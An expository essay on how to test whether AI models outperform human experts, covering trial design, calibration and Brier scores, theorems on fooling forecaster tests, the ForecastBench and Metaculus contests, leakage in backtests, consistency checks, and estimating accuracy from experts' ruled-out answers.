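R² is 1 if the predictions lie exactly on a straight line against the results, and 0 if they are unrelated. Under simple statistical assumptions, picking the change that a model ranks highest achieves a share of the best possible gain equal to the square root of R². For Claude Opus 5.5, R² was 0.49, so that share is 70%. But these were old competitions with public leaderboards, so the models may have read about what worked in them. No people made predictions, so the experiment can't show that any model does better than experts.

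Bansal and colleagues also ran a check that the 2025 trial lacked. They had two models carry out the same 66 changes, and 58 of the results were nearly identical. In these narrow tasks, the result depended mostly on the idea rather than on which model carried it out.

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.85, as well as or better than human forecasters' predictions did. This doesn't mean that the predicted sizes were right, because the correlation would still be 0.85 if GPT-4 had predicted every effect to be twice as large. Bansal and colleagues note that language models tend to overestimate the effects in such experiments, whereas the models in their own study underestimated large changes.

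### Advice that nobody follows

These researchers could carry out whatever they drew, but a doctor will often refuse to act on a model's advice. The numbers in the medical examples below are invented. Suppose that a model suspects cancer in 100 patients whom doctors have cleared. The doctors find 20 of these warnings convincing, order biopsies (tests of a tissue sample) for those patients, and discover cancer in ten. The model was right for half of the patients they tested, but nobody knows whether the other 80 have cancer. Depending on how many of them do, the model was right for anywhere from 10% to 90% of the 100 patients.

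Testing more patients whom doctors already suspect wouldn't narrow this range much. The doctors tested only the patients whose warnings convinced them, so outcomes are known only for those patients. The examiner could instead test a random 40 of the 80 remaining patients, if the biopsy is safe enough to justify it. Otherwise, the examiner has to follow all 80 long enough for most cancers to become apparent.

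Treatments are harder to test than diagnoses. Whether a patient has a tumour doesn't depend on whether anyone believes the model, but a patient can't receive both the model's treatment and the doctor's, so nobody sees what the untried treatment would have done. A trial can randomly assign patients to one treatment or the other and compare the two groups. If specialists rate both treatments beforehand, the examiner can also see whether they preferred the one that turned out better.

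Such a trial works best if it includes only patients for whom the model and the doctor disagree. Suppose they disagree about one patient in ten, and in those cases the model's choice raises the chance of recovery from 60% to 70%. A trial of these patients alone would need about 350 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit at the usual significance threshold. A trial of all patients would need about 37,500 per group, because nine in ten would get the same treatment either way, which would shrink the overall difference to one percentage point.

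Doctors in the trial may still refuse to follow the model. If they follow it for only half of the patients assigned to its advice, the measured benefit shrinks from ten points to five and the trial needs about 1,470 patients per group. Counting only the patients whose doctors complied would bring the measured benefit back to ten points, but it would also bring back the selection that the lottery was supposed to prevent. An ethics committee may also forbid the trial if specialists are convinced that the model's treatment is harmful, and those are the cases in which a correct model would differ most from the experts.

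Dropouts cause a similar problem. In the 2025 trial, 66 researchers started and 43 finished. All but one of the others gave personal reasons, and Si and colleagues excluded the remaining project because its idea was too vague to carry out. That is an important failure, so excluding it makes the source of the idea look slightly better than it should. Random assignment gives both sources an equal chance of getting a careless or unlucky researcher, but people may still give up more often on one kind of idea.

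### What random assignment can't repair

Random assignment makes luck equally likely to favour either group, but luck has little effect on the result only when there are many cases. In the treatment example, one recovery multiplies the odds that the model's treatment is better by only 70/60, or about 1.17. Ten recoveries in a row multiply them by less than five. One case can be convincing only if success would otherwise be very unlikely, as with Goldman's doctor who picks the right medicine from tens of thousands. If only 2% of patients recovered without the treatment and 70% with it, one recovery would multiply the odds by 35.

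Advice can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model warns that a patient will get worse overnight. The nurses watch her closely, treat the first symptoms, and she recovers. The warning looks wrong, although it may have saved her. Randomly choosing which nurses see the warnings would show whether the warnings help patients, but not how often they are accurate. The examiner could measure accuracy only by recording the warnings and hiding them from the staff, which is hard to defend when a patient may be in danger.

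Predictions about research have the same weakness. A team told that its idea will probably fail may work less on it and so make the prediction come true. The examiner can prevent this by keeping predictions sealed until the experiment ends. Somebody has to read a proposal to carry it out, but the examiner can still keep its author's name and its ratings sealed.

Random assignment doesn't shorten the wait, either. Awards, citations and acceptance by a journal take months or years, as Li and Chen note, and they depend on timing and on who the authors are. Doctors can check after a few months whether a tumour has shrunk, instead of waiting five years to see who survives, but a drug may shrink tumours without prolonging lives. Experts therefore still have to judge whether shrinkage is a good enough sign of survival.

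How much a delay matters depends on what the trial is testing. If a model proposes a treatment in 2026 and a trial finds in 2031 that the treatment prolongs lives, that finding is just as useful to patients even if nobody runs the model any more. But if the trial measures how often the model gives good advice, the developer will probably have replaced the model by the time the results come out.

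## Does good calibration prove superior knowledge?

An examiner can check many forecasts within weeks or months, and so collect hundreds of results before the model is out of date. Forecasters, who usually state probabilities, have good calibration if those probabilities match how often events happen, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Good calibration doesn't prove superior knowledge, because a forecaster who knows nothing about a subject can achieve it. Scoring better than experts on the same questions, fixed in advance, is much stronger evidence of superior knowledge. In 2026 the best AI systems roughly caught up with the best human forecasters, but the contests had too few questions to show which were better.

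### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecaster's probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who is always certain and right scores 0.

Suppose three people forecast the same 100 events, 30 of which happen. Maria gives every event a 30% chance. Paul gives 60 events a 10% chance, and 6 of them happen. He gives the other 40 a 60% chance, and 24 of them happen. Ruth gives a 60% chance to each of the 30 events that happen and a 40% chance to each of the 70 that don't.

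Anyone can split their scores into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

Calculating the parts starts with grouping the events by the forecaster's stated probability. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share, so it measures how far a forecaster separates events that happen from those that don't. Paul's discrimination is 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.06. Base-rate uncertainty is the overall share of events that happened times the share that didn't, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and is the same for everyone who answers these questions.

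| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Paul | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Ruth | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

Maria and Paul are both perfectly calibrated, but Maria can't tell which events are more likely to happen. Ruth is badly calibrated, but her forecasts perfectly separate the events that happen from those that don't. Anyone who noticed this pattern could read her 40% as "no" and her 60% as "yes" and get a perfect score of 0.

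Calibration can also be improved easily without learning anything about the events. Developers can compare a model's past forecasts with the outcomes and make its new forecasts more or less extreme accordingly, a correction known as Platt scaling. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims about AI forecasters, describes a model that beat a human crowd only after this correction, which nobody had applied to the crowd's forecasts.

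The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* and says *q*, her expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

She can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if *q* equals *p*. If she believes 70%, her expected score is 0.21 if she says 70%, 0.25 if she says 90%, and 0.30 if she says 100%. A rule that used the absolute difference instead of its square would reward exaggeration, because her expected score would be 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%.

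Forecasting honestly is the best strategy only for someone who wants a good average score. If hundreds of people compete and only first place matters, a contestant may do better with forecasts more extreme than their actual beliefs, because these occasionally produce a winning score.

A Brier score alone can't identify an expert, because it also depends on how predictable the events are. A person who knows that a coin is fair scores 0.25 on its tosses, which is worse than Maria's score, even though she knew only a base rate. Mathematicians and economists have therefore asked whether any test of a single forecaster can separate people who know something from people who don't.

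### Staying calibrated by tossing coins

In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can become calibrated without even knowing the base rate. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes the result as showing that anyone with a random device can produce forecasts that eventually become calibrated, whatever sequence of events occurs.

In a simplified version of the argument, a man forecasts rain while knowing nothing about weather. He can give any chance of rain from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. For each of these percentages, he keeps a running error, which is the number of rainy days among the days he gave that forecast minus the number expected from the forecast. If he has said 40% on 20 days and it rained on ten of them, the error for 40% is +2, because 40% of 20 is eight.

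The error for 0% can't be negative, since it can't rain on fewer than 0% of days. The error for 100% can't be positive. So the scale must contain either a number with no error, which he uses, or two neighbouring numbers between which the error changes from positive to negative. If, for example, 40% has an error of +2 and 50% has an error of −2, he tosses a coin to choose between them.

| Weather | If he says 40% | If he says 50% | Average change in the size of his errors |
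|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Error grows by 0.6 | Error shrinks by 0.5 | +0.05 |
| Dry | Error shrinks by 0.4 | Error grows by 0.5 | +0.05 |

The average harm to the forecaster's calibration is the same in both rows, so it can't get much worse whatever the weather does. When the two errors differ in size, he uses a weighted coin. Over many days, his errors stay small compared with the number of forecasts, and a finer probability scale makes them smaller.

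The forecaster needs to randomize his forecasts with a coin because an opponent who could predict them could ruin his calibration. The opponent would make it rain whenever the forecast was going to be below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so the forecasts would never match how often it rained. The method works only if nobody can see how the coin lands before the weather is settled.

### Why stricter tests of one forecaster also fail

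In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved that using a cleverer test than calibration doesn't help if the test uses only a limited record of the forecasts made and the events that followed. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) restates his theorem. If the test is likely to pass every expert who knows the true probabilities, then a person who knows nothing can also pass it with almost the same probability, whatever happens.

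The proof treats the test as a game in which nature chooses the process that produces the events and an impostor chooses the forecasts. Suppose that a true expert always has at least a 95% chance of passing. If the impostor knew how nature would choose, he could announce the true probabilities and have the same chance. This holds even if nature picks the process at random, because a lottery over processes is itself a process with definite probabilities. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games with a winner and a loser, then implies that the impostor doesn't need to know nature's choice. A single random method of forecasting gives him almost a 95% chance of passing, whatever process nature chooses.

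The impostor can therefore pass because the test is fair to real experts. Olszewski and Sandroni use a contract to show why this matters. A tester pays a forecaster in advance for his probabilities and fines him if he later fails the test, hoping that only a real expert will sign. Suppose the payment is $100, the fine is $1,000, and an impostor can pass 99% of the time. His expected fine is $10, so he signs too.

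Sandroni's proof shows that a deceptive strategy exists, but not how to compute it, and Sandroni and Shmaya note that using it may be complicated. Real forecasters are unlikely to follow such a strategy. The theorem still undermines any claim that a forecaster who passes such a test must be knowledgeable. For calibration tests, the coin method is simple enough for anyone to use.

### What a tester would need instead

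Olszewski and Sandroni avoid the theorem by requiring the expert to submit a complete theory before the first event. The theory must give the probability of the next event after every possible history, including histories that never occur.

Their test begins with an infinite list of sequences, chosen so that every finite history is the start of at least one of them. Around each listed sequence, the tester marks a zone of other sequences that match it for a long time before diverging. She makes the zones so small that, according to the expert's theory, the data have at most a 1% chance in total of landing in any of them. She then repeats this with total chances of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on, and rejects the theory only if the data land in a zone every time. A theory that gives the true probabilities therefore has no chance of being rejected.

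An impostor can pick his theory at random, but the danger zones of all the theories he might pick surround the same listed sequences. Some sequences lie in the danger zones of practically every such theory, and if one of those sequences occurs, he is certain to fail.

The drawback is that nobody knows how likely such a sequence is. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that these sequences form a large set in a topological sense, which describes how they are spread among all sequences, not how probable they are. They also show that an impostor with any finite list of processes that might generate the data can make his rejection unlikely under all of them. The original test also needs infinite data, though they describe a version for finite records. A person can't state the required forecast for every possible history, and even a language model could state only a tiny fraction of these forecasts.

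Sandroni and Shmaya use only the forecasts actually made, but they assume that the tester knows something about the process. In their simplest example, each event is a toss of the same, possibly biased coin. The expert must state one probability and never change it, and he passes if it equals the long-run frequency exactly. Someone who doesn't know the bias has almost no chance of guessing an exact value such as 0.3172….

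They extend this to every process in which the order of events doesn't matter, but again only with infinite data. With a finite record, however long, an impostor can pass any such test that is fair to experts. Even if the record is long enough for the tester to estimate the coin's bias as precisely as she likes, she can't be sure of exposing him.

### Testing forecasters against each other

Two papers from 2008 offer a more practical solution. *Comparative Testing of Experts*, by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, compares two forecasters by the probabilities they gave to the outcomes that occurred. For Maria and Paul, the tester multiplies together the probabilities each forecaster gave to the 100 results. Paul's product is about 2.3 million times as large as Maria's, although both were perfectly calibrated.

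An impostor can't easily win this comparison. If Paul's forecasts are the true probabilities, any rival has at most a 1% chance of ever getting ahead of him by a factor of 100, however the rival chooses his forecasts. To avoid falling far behind, a rival must make nearly the same forecasts as Paul.

Sandroni's argument fails here because there is a second forecaster. When a lottery selects the process, an ignorant person can still announce the probabilities for the lottery as a whole. That is enough to pass when he is tested alone, but a rival who knows which process was selected will make better forecasts.

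In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart propose a related test called cross-calibration. The tester groups events by both forecasters' predictions and checks whether each forecaster is calibrated within every group. Maria fails because she said 30% in both groups, but 60% of the events happened where Paul said 60% and only 10% happened where he said 10%. Paul passes in both groups. A true expert is sure to pass in the long run whatever the other forecasters do. An impostor tested alongside a true expert fails for all but a small set of possible processes, though "small" again has only a topological meaning.

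Comparing a model with the best experts on the same questions directly tests the claim that it knows more than they do. The comparison can't show that the winner knows the true probabilities, because even if both sides are ignorant, one will usually score better. But a model can know more than experts without knowing the true probabilities.

### Calibrated forecasts that mislead

A forecaster who knows the true probabilities can also use a calibration test to hide some of what they know. Suppose a financial analyst earns a commission whenever her client buys a certain asset. The asset has an 80% chance of rising on half of the days and a 20% chance on the other half, and only the analyst can tell the days apart. Her client buys whenever she says the asset has at least a 50% chance of rising.

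If she is honest, he buys on half the days. If she says 50% every day, he buys every day and her commission doubles. The asset rises on half the days, so he finds her perfectly calibrated, even though half of his purchases had only a 20% chance of success.

Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, work out how much an expert can gain this way. She can give the same forecast on days with different true chances, as long as that forecast equals their average. The analyst could not say 80% every day, because the client would notice that the asset rose on only half of the days. When the penalty for failing the calibration test is high enough, the most the expert can gain is the same as in a standard model of persuasion, where a sender commits in advance to a rule about what she will reveal, so the test can take the place of that commitment.

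Jain and Perchet give an example with ten days of weather. Each day has an 80% chance of having the same weather as the day before. The test allows an average calibration error of 0.1. The table adds Brier scores calculated from their ten days.

| Forecasts | Calibration test | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful: 80% or 20% | Passes | 0.16 |
| Vague: 60% or 40% | Passes | 0.24 |
| Extreme: 100% or 0% | Fails | 0.20 |

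The extreme forecasts have a better Brier score than the vague ones, but they fail the calibration test and the vague ones pass. A client who relied on that test would therefore keep the less accurate adviser.

An expert may also have reasons other than commissions to be vague. In another example, a financial platform wants users to think its forecasts are precise, but it also wants them to spend time on its site, and vague forecasts make them look for more information. Each day, the true chance that the market is in a good state is either 5% or 95%. If its two aims are weighted suitably, the platform does best by announcing 15% or 85%. To stay calibrated, on one day in nine it announces 85% when the true chance is 5%, or 15% when the true chance is 95%.

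Jain and Perchet also defend the client's reliance on calibration. In the long run, a person who follows calibrated forecasts does at least as well as he would by repeating the best single choice every day. This guarantee is modest, since the analyst's client, who buys every day, would do better with honest forecasts. A competing analyst who announced 80% and 20% would expose the problem, because her Brier score would be 0.16, against 0.25 for always saying 50%.

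### ForecastBench and its human baseline

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who were exceptionally accurate in earlier forecasting contests. It uses only questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the other half from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. In 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best language model.

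In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, meaning that the institute, which runs ForecastBench, could not rule out equal accuracy. The *p*-value was 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. On a preliminary ranking that covers only database questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

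A high *p*-value means the data are compatible with equality, but they may also be compatible with a sizeable gap. The superforecasters and the AI systems also answered different questions. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the published data, 39 superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day in July 2024, and 57 of their market questions had outcomes by August 2026. AI systems had answered up to 3,076 market questions from 33 rounds, none of which overlapped with those 57.

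The superforecasters and Cassi's system answered different sets of questions, so ForecastBench adjusts each Brier score by subtracting the score that the market price would have received on the same questions. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 against the market's 0.1003, an improvement of 0.0173. Cassi's system improved on the market by 0.0220. Its lead of 0.0047 is meaningful only if the market was equally easy to beat on both sets.

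Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has an interest in doubting this result, but its objections are reasonable. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that developers enter several AI systems every two weeks, so one of them will eventually pass the human score by luck. Its *Not So Fast* adds that the AI systems keep improving while the human score still dates from 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

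A model can also score well by copying other people's forecasts. On ForecastBench's market questions, most entrants can see a price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and that price already combines many people's judgments. Epoch AI explains that ForecastBench converts scores to an index on which 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. Dominus found that ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored about 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged.

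Of the 527 AI and human entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly worse than the market price they had seen. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, and each would have been significantly better if tested alone (*p* = 0.004 and 0.017). The superforecasters had also seen the price, so copying it doesn't explain Cassi's score relative to theirs. But a model can come close to expert accuracy on these questions by repeating the market price.

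### Contests on shared questions

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a contest closer to the theorists' design. In its FutureEval tournaments, a team of AI systems, or bots, and a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions, and the organisers hide the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The bot team consists of the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the shared questions.

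The scoring is logarithmic. On a yes/no question, a score of −20 means that the bot team gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, and −1.25 means about 1% lower. These are the bot team's average scores in six seasons:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Clear win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
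| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots and professionals both answered 99 questions in the spring season. The professionals did better on 64% of them, but the bots' wins were often larger. According to Metaculus, the true average difference in score could plausibly be from −4.87 to 2.37, where a positive number means the bots did better. The bots were slightly ahead on questions that asked for a number (3.47) and slightly behind on yes/no questions (−2.51), although there were few questions of each type.

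Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported the latest season on 1 December. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, with a *p*-value of 0.935. The gap was smaller than in the spring but less precisely estimated, because the *p*-value implies a plausible range of roughly −6.5 to 6. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the near tie applies only to a few well-chosen bots.

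Between the two reports, an AI won the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to anyone. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs took first, second and fifth place on 5 September, ahead of hundreds of other entrants. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimates he spent less than 150 hours and a few thousand dollars on it.

The Cup is weaker evidence than FutureEval, even though a bot finished first. Its entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the winner among hundreds is usually lucky as well as skilled. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) compares such results to exhibition matches. Its author, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, nevertheless changed his mind during the year and now thinks AI forecasters are close to human performance.

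### How many questions a small lead needs

Whether a lead could be luck depends on its size, on the number of questions, and on how much the difference between the two forecasters varies from one question to the next. Let *d* be the average difference in score and *s* its standard deviation across questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual significance threshold, a contest needs about

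*n* = (2.8 × *s* / *d*)²

questions. Between Maria and Paul, *d* is 0.06 and *s* is about 0.21, so about 95 questions are enough. Few real contests are so uneven.

The superforecasters' 57 market questions give a rough value of *s* for real forecasters. Dominus puts their improvement on the market between 0.0016 and 0.0354, which implies *s* is about 0.065. The table assumes two strong forecasters would differ by about as much from question to question.

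| Difference in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.0173 (superforecasters against the market) | about 110 |
| 0.01 | about 330 |
| 0.0047 (Cassi's lead over superforecasters) | about 1,500 |
| 0.002 | about 8,300 |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of questions needed to confirm it. Confirming Cassi's lead would take about 1,500 shared questions, but only 57 of the superforecasters' questions have outcomes.

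The same calculation applies to FutureEval. The spring range implies that *s* was about 18 points, so a season of 99 questions can reliably detect a gap of about five points. That was enough to detect the professionals' 20-point lead in 2025, but reliably detecting a gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,650 questions, and a gap of 0.26 points would take about 38,000.

These figures are too low if the questions are related. Ten questions about the price of oil may all depend on the same war, so a forecaster who guesses right about the war gains on all ten. If questions come in groups of ten and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3, a contest needs 3.7 times as many questions. Testing Cassi's lead would then take about 5,600 questions instead of 1,500.

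An entry picked as the best of many also needs stronger evidence behind it. Dominus calculates that about 90 of the 527 entries could be as good as the market price. If all 90 were, about two would look significantly better by luck alone, and two did. Cassi's system and the superforecasters remain interesting because other people had singled them out before Dominus ran the tests.

### Leakage from the future

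Developers could collect thousands of questions quickly by testing a model on past events. They can give the model only the information available on an earlier date and rerun the test after every change, which they can't do with a human forecaster. Several AI forecasting companies improve their systems this way, according to Hindustan Times. But the results are trustworthy only if the model has no information about the outcomes.

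*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Daniel Paleka and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways that answers can leak to a model when it is tested on past events. The model's training data may run later than its developer's stated cut-off date. A search restricted to pages published before a certain date may return an old page that somebody has since updated. The choice of questions can also give an answer away. If someone in 2026 builds a test from questions that already have outcomes, and one of them asks whether an event will happen before 2030, the answer must be yes, because a "no" could not be known until 2030.

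*AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a system that scored 0.108 on two past rounds of ForecastBench, where the superforecasters' median was 0.111. Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of the search results. If the system read 20 results for each question, and leaks were spread at random, about 28% of the questions would have at least one leak.

A small amount of leakage would be enough to produce the system's lead of 0.003. If the search results contained the answers to 3% of the questions, and the system would otherwise have scored 0.111, its score would fall by about 0.003. The leaks may have been harmless, but we can't tell from the score alone. The developers also tested the system on 64 live markets in August 2025, where leakage was not a concern, but said these were too few to distinguish the system's performance from the market's.

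Live contests avoid leakage because nobody knows the outcomes when the forecasters answer. They also prevent developers from tuning a system to a particular set of past events. But forecasts can't be scored until the outcomes are known, so a contest of 1,500 independent questions may take years.

### Which questions a better score covers

Beating experts on enough shared questions, fixed in advance, is good evidence that a model forecasts better than they do on questions of that kind and over that length of time. The kind of question matters because different kinds require different skills. Looking up past figures and calculating base rates, which AI systems do quickly, helps with database questions, while market questions more often concern one-off events that require judgment.

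Superforecasters are generalists, so beating them on elections and commodity prices doesn't show that a model can beat oncologists on tumours. Goldman's novice could use the model's record on public events to decide whom to trust about the next election, but would need a separate record on questions about cancer.

Accuracy also falls as forecasts reach further ahead. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still have an advantage over AI when forecasting years ahead, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

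Decision-makers often want a conditional forecast, such as whether a stock market crash would become more or less likely if a certain party won the election. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute's researchers expected that the systems had since improved but still trailed the best superforecasters, and they were preparing a new test. These forecasts are also harder to score, because if the party loses, there is no outcome to check the forecast against.

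## What can be tested when no answer ever arrives?

Questions other than conditional forecasts may also never get an answer. Nobody will learn whether a company would have done better with the strategy it rejected, and historians may never agree on what caused a war. Examiners can still partly test a model on such questions by looking for contradictions among its answers, asking specialists which answers are impossible, comparing its answers with those of other people or models, or paying to settle a random few. To trust the rest of its answers, they also have to assume that its record on checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones, and the available evidence gives reasons to doubt this.

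### Answers that contradict each other

Suppose a company asks a model whether to enter a new market, and the model gives the plan a 70% chance of success. In separate conversations, it gives a 60% chance if the main competitor cuts its prices and a 50% chance if the competitor doesn't. One of those two things must happen, so the overall chance has to lie between 50% and 60%. Even if the company never enters the market, it knows that at least one of the three answers is wrong, though not which one.

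In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed a way to test models that surpass people. The examiner finds questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, asks each one separately, and checks whether the model's answers have the same relationship.

"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tests whether the evaluations of Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human, are consistent with each other. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. Yet in about 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, doing so changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at 0% once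 Black had made that move. An amateur who would lose every game to Leela can see that these evaluations conflict.

Language models contradicted themselves far more often. For 11% of questions, the probabilities GPT-4 gave for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. GPT-3.5 made bail decisions about 1,560 suspects, and in 78 cases it refused bail but changed its decision when the same suspect was given a worse criminal record.

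*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures contradictions between a model's forecasts by how much money a trader could make from them. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the two main US parties a 60% chance of winning the presidency and will buy bets at those prices. A trader can sell it a $1 bet on each party for 60 cents, collecting $1.20 and paying out at most $1, whoever wins. In more than half of the tests on an event and its opposite, the probabilities given by OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, conflicted at least as badly as 50% and 60% would.

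Newer models do better on some checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested did very well on two simple ones, one of which requires a model to give an outcome at least as high a probability as any outcome that implies it. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven current models on the harder rule from the market example, which requires the overall chance to equal the average of the chances in each case, weighted by how likely each case is. The models read short records, such as the past accuracy of several news sources, and answered each question in a separate conversation. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the averages implied by their other answers by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points.

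Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger contradictions that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Asking these models several times and averaging the answers would therefore not remove these contradictions.

### Consistent answers that are wrong

If the model in the market example thought a price cut had a 50% chance, it could make its answers consistent by lowering its 70% to 55%, but the plan's real chance of success might be 10%. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who says 50% to everything passes several of the checks. So passing doesn't show that a model knows anything, and neither does good calibration.

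Consistency still gives some information about accuracy. When Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters built on different language models, the less consistent ones tended to have worse Brier scores, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.85 depending on the questions and the measure. Part of the correlation exists because better models do better at both. Error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.38 and 0.55. The check on opposites was unreliable, because on one set of questions the forecasters that did worse on it had slightly better Brier scores.

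Potash found the same tendency within each model, where less consistent answers were also less accurate (correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Some of this is arithmetic, since two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. An examiner could start by distrusting the least consistent answers. But even where GPT-6.1 Sol was most consistent, its average error was comparable to saying 56% when the truth is 50%.

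Removing a model's contradictions doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of reconciling a model's forecasts. The model, a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news, answered ForecastBench questions and related ones, such as each question's opposite.

| Method | Contradictions removed | Change in Brier score (lower is better) |
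|---|---|---|
| Untrained language model reconciles the forecasts | 100% | +4.0% |
| Formula moves the forecasts to a consistent set | 100% | −2.8% |
| Trained model reconciles them after reading the forecaster's reasoning | 82–90% | −9.3% |

The untrained model made the forecasts perfectly consistent but less accurate. The trained model did best, but its training included the outcomes of earlier questions, and questions that never get an answer have no outcomes to train on.

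### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Experts who don't know the answer to a question may still know that certain answers are wrong. Suppose people abandoned a medieval town because of drought, plague, war or the loss of a trade route. No scholar can say which, but a climate scientist might rule out drought from tree rings. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show how to estimate a model's accuracy using only experts' judgments that particular answers are wrong.

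For each question, the examiner picks one of the *K* options at random and asks the specialist in that field whether it is the answer. If the specialist says yes, the examiner has the correct answer and sets the question aside. If the specialist says no, the examiner knows one wrong option, which is equally likely to be any of the *K* − 1 wrong ones. A model that answered correctly can't have chosen the ruled-out option, while a model that answered wrongly chose it with probability 1/(*K* − 1). If *A* is the model's accuracy and *q* is the share of these questions on which it chose the ruled-out option, then

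*q* = (1 − *A*) / (*K* − 1), so *A* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*q*

With four options and a *q* of 5%, the model's accuracy is 85%.

Ruled-out options give a less precise estimate than correct answers do. In this example, it takes about 3.4 ruled-out options to learn as much as from one correct answer. With 300 ruled-out options, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, compared with 4 for 300 correct answers.

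Yin and colleagues tried the method on small OpenAI models, using multiple-choice tests with known answers. The table compares the models' accuracy on each full test with the estimate from 300 ruled-out options (120 for GPQA), averaged over three runs.

| Test | Accuracy from the full answer key | Estimate from ruled-out options | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 78.0% | 77.0% | 12.5 points |
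| MedQA (medical licensing exam) | 92.7% | 92.7% | 1.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59.5% | 59.2% | 3.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 44.2% | 48.4% | 10.8 |
| MATH, with step-by-step reasoning | 83.9% | 80.4% | 2.8 |

The averages were close, but single runs could be far off, especially on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options. The method did worst when a model had to assign 496 financial reports to 16 industries, where the estimate averaged 10.8%, compared with 19.4% from a sample of correct answers.

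The researchers generated the ruled-out options from the answer keys, without consulting any specialists. Their results therefore confirm the arithmetic but don't test its assumptions, any of which could fail in practice.

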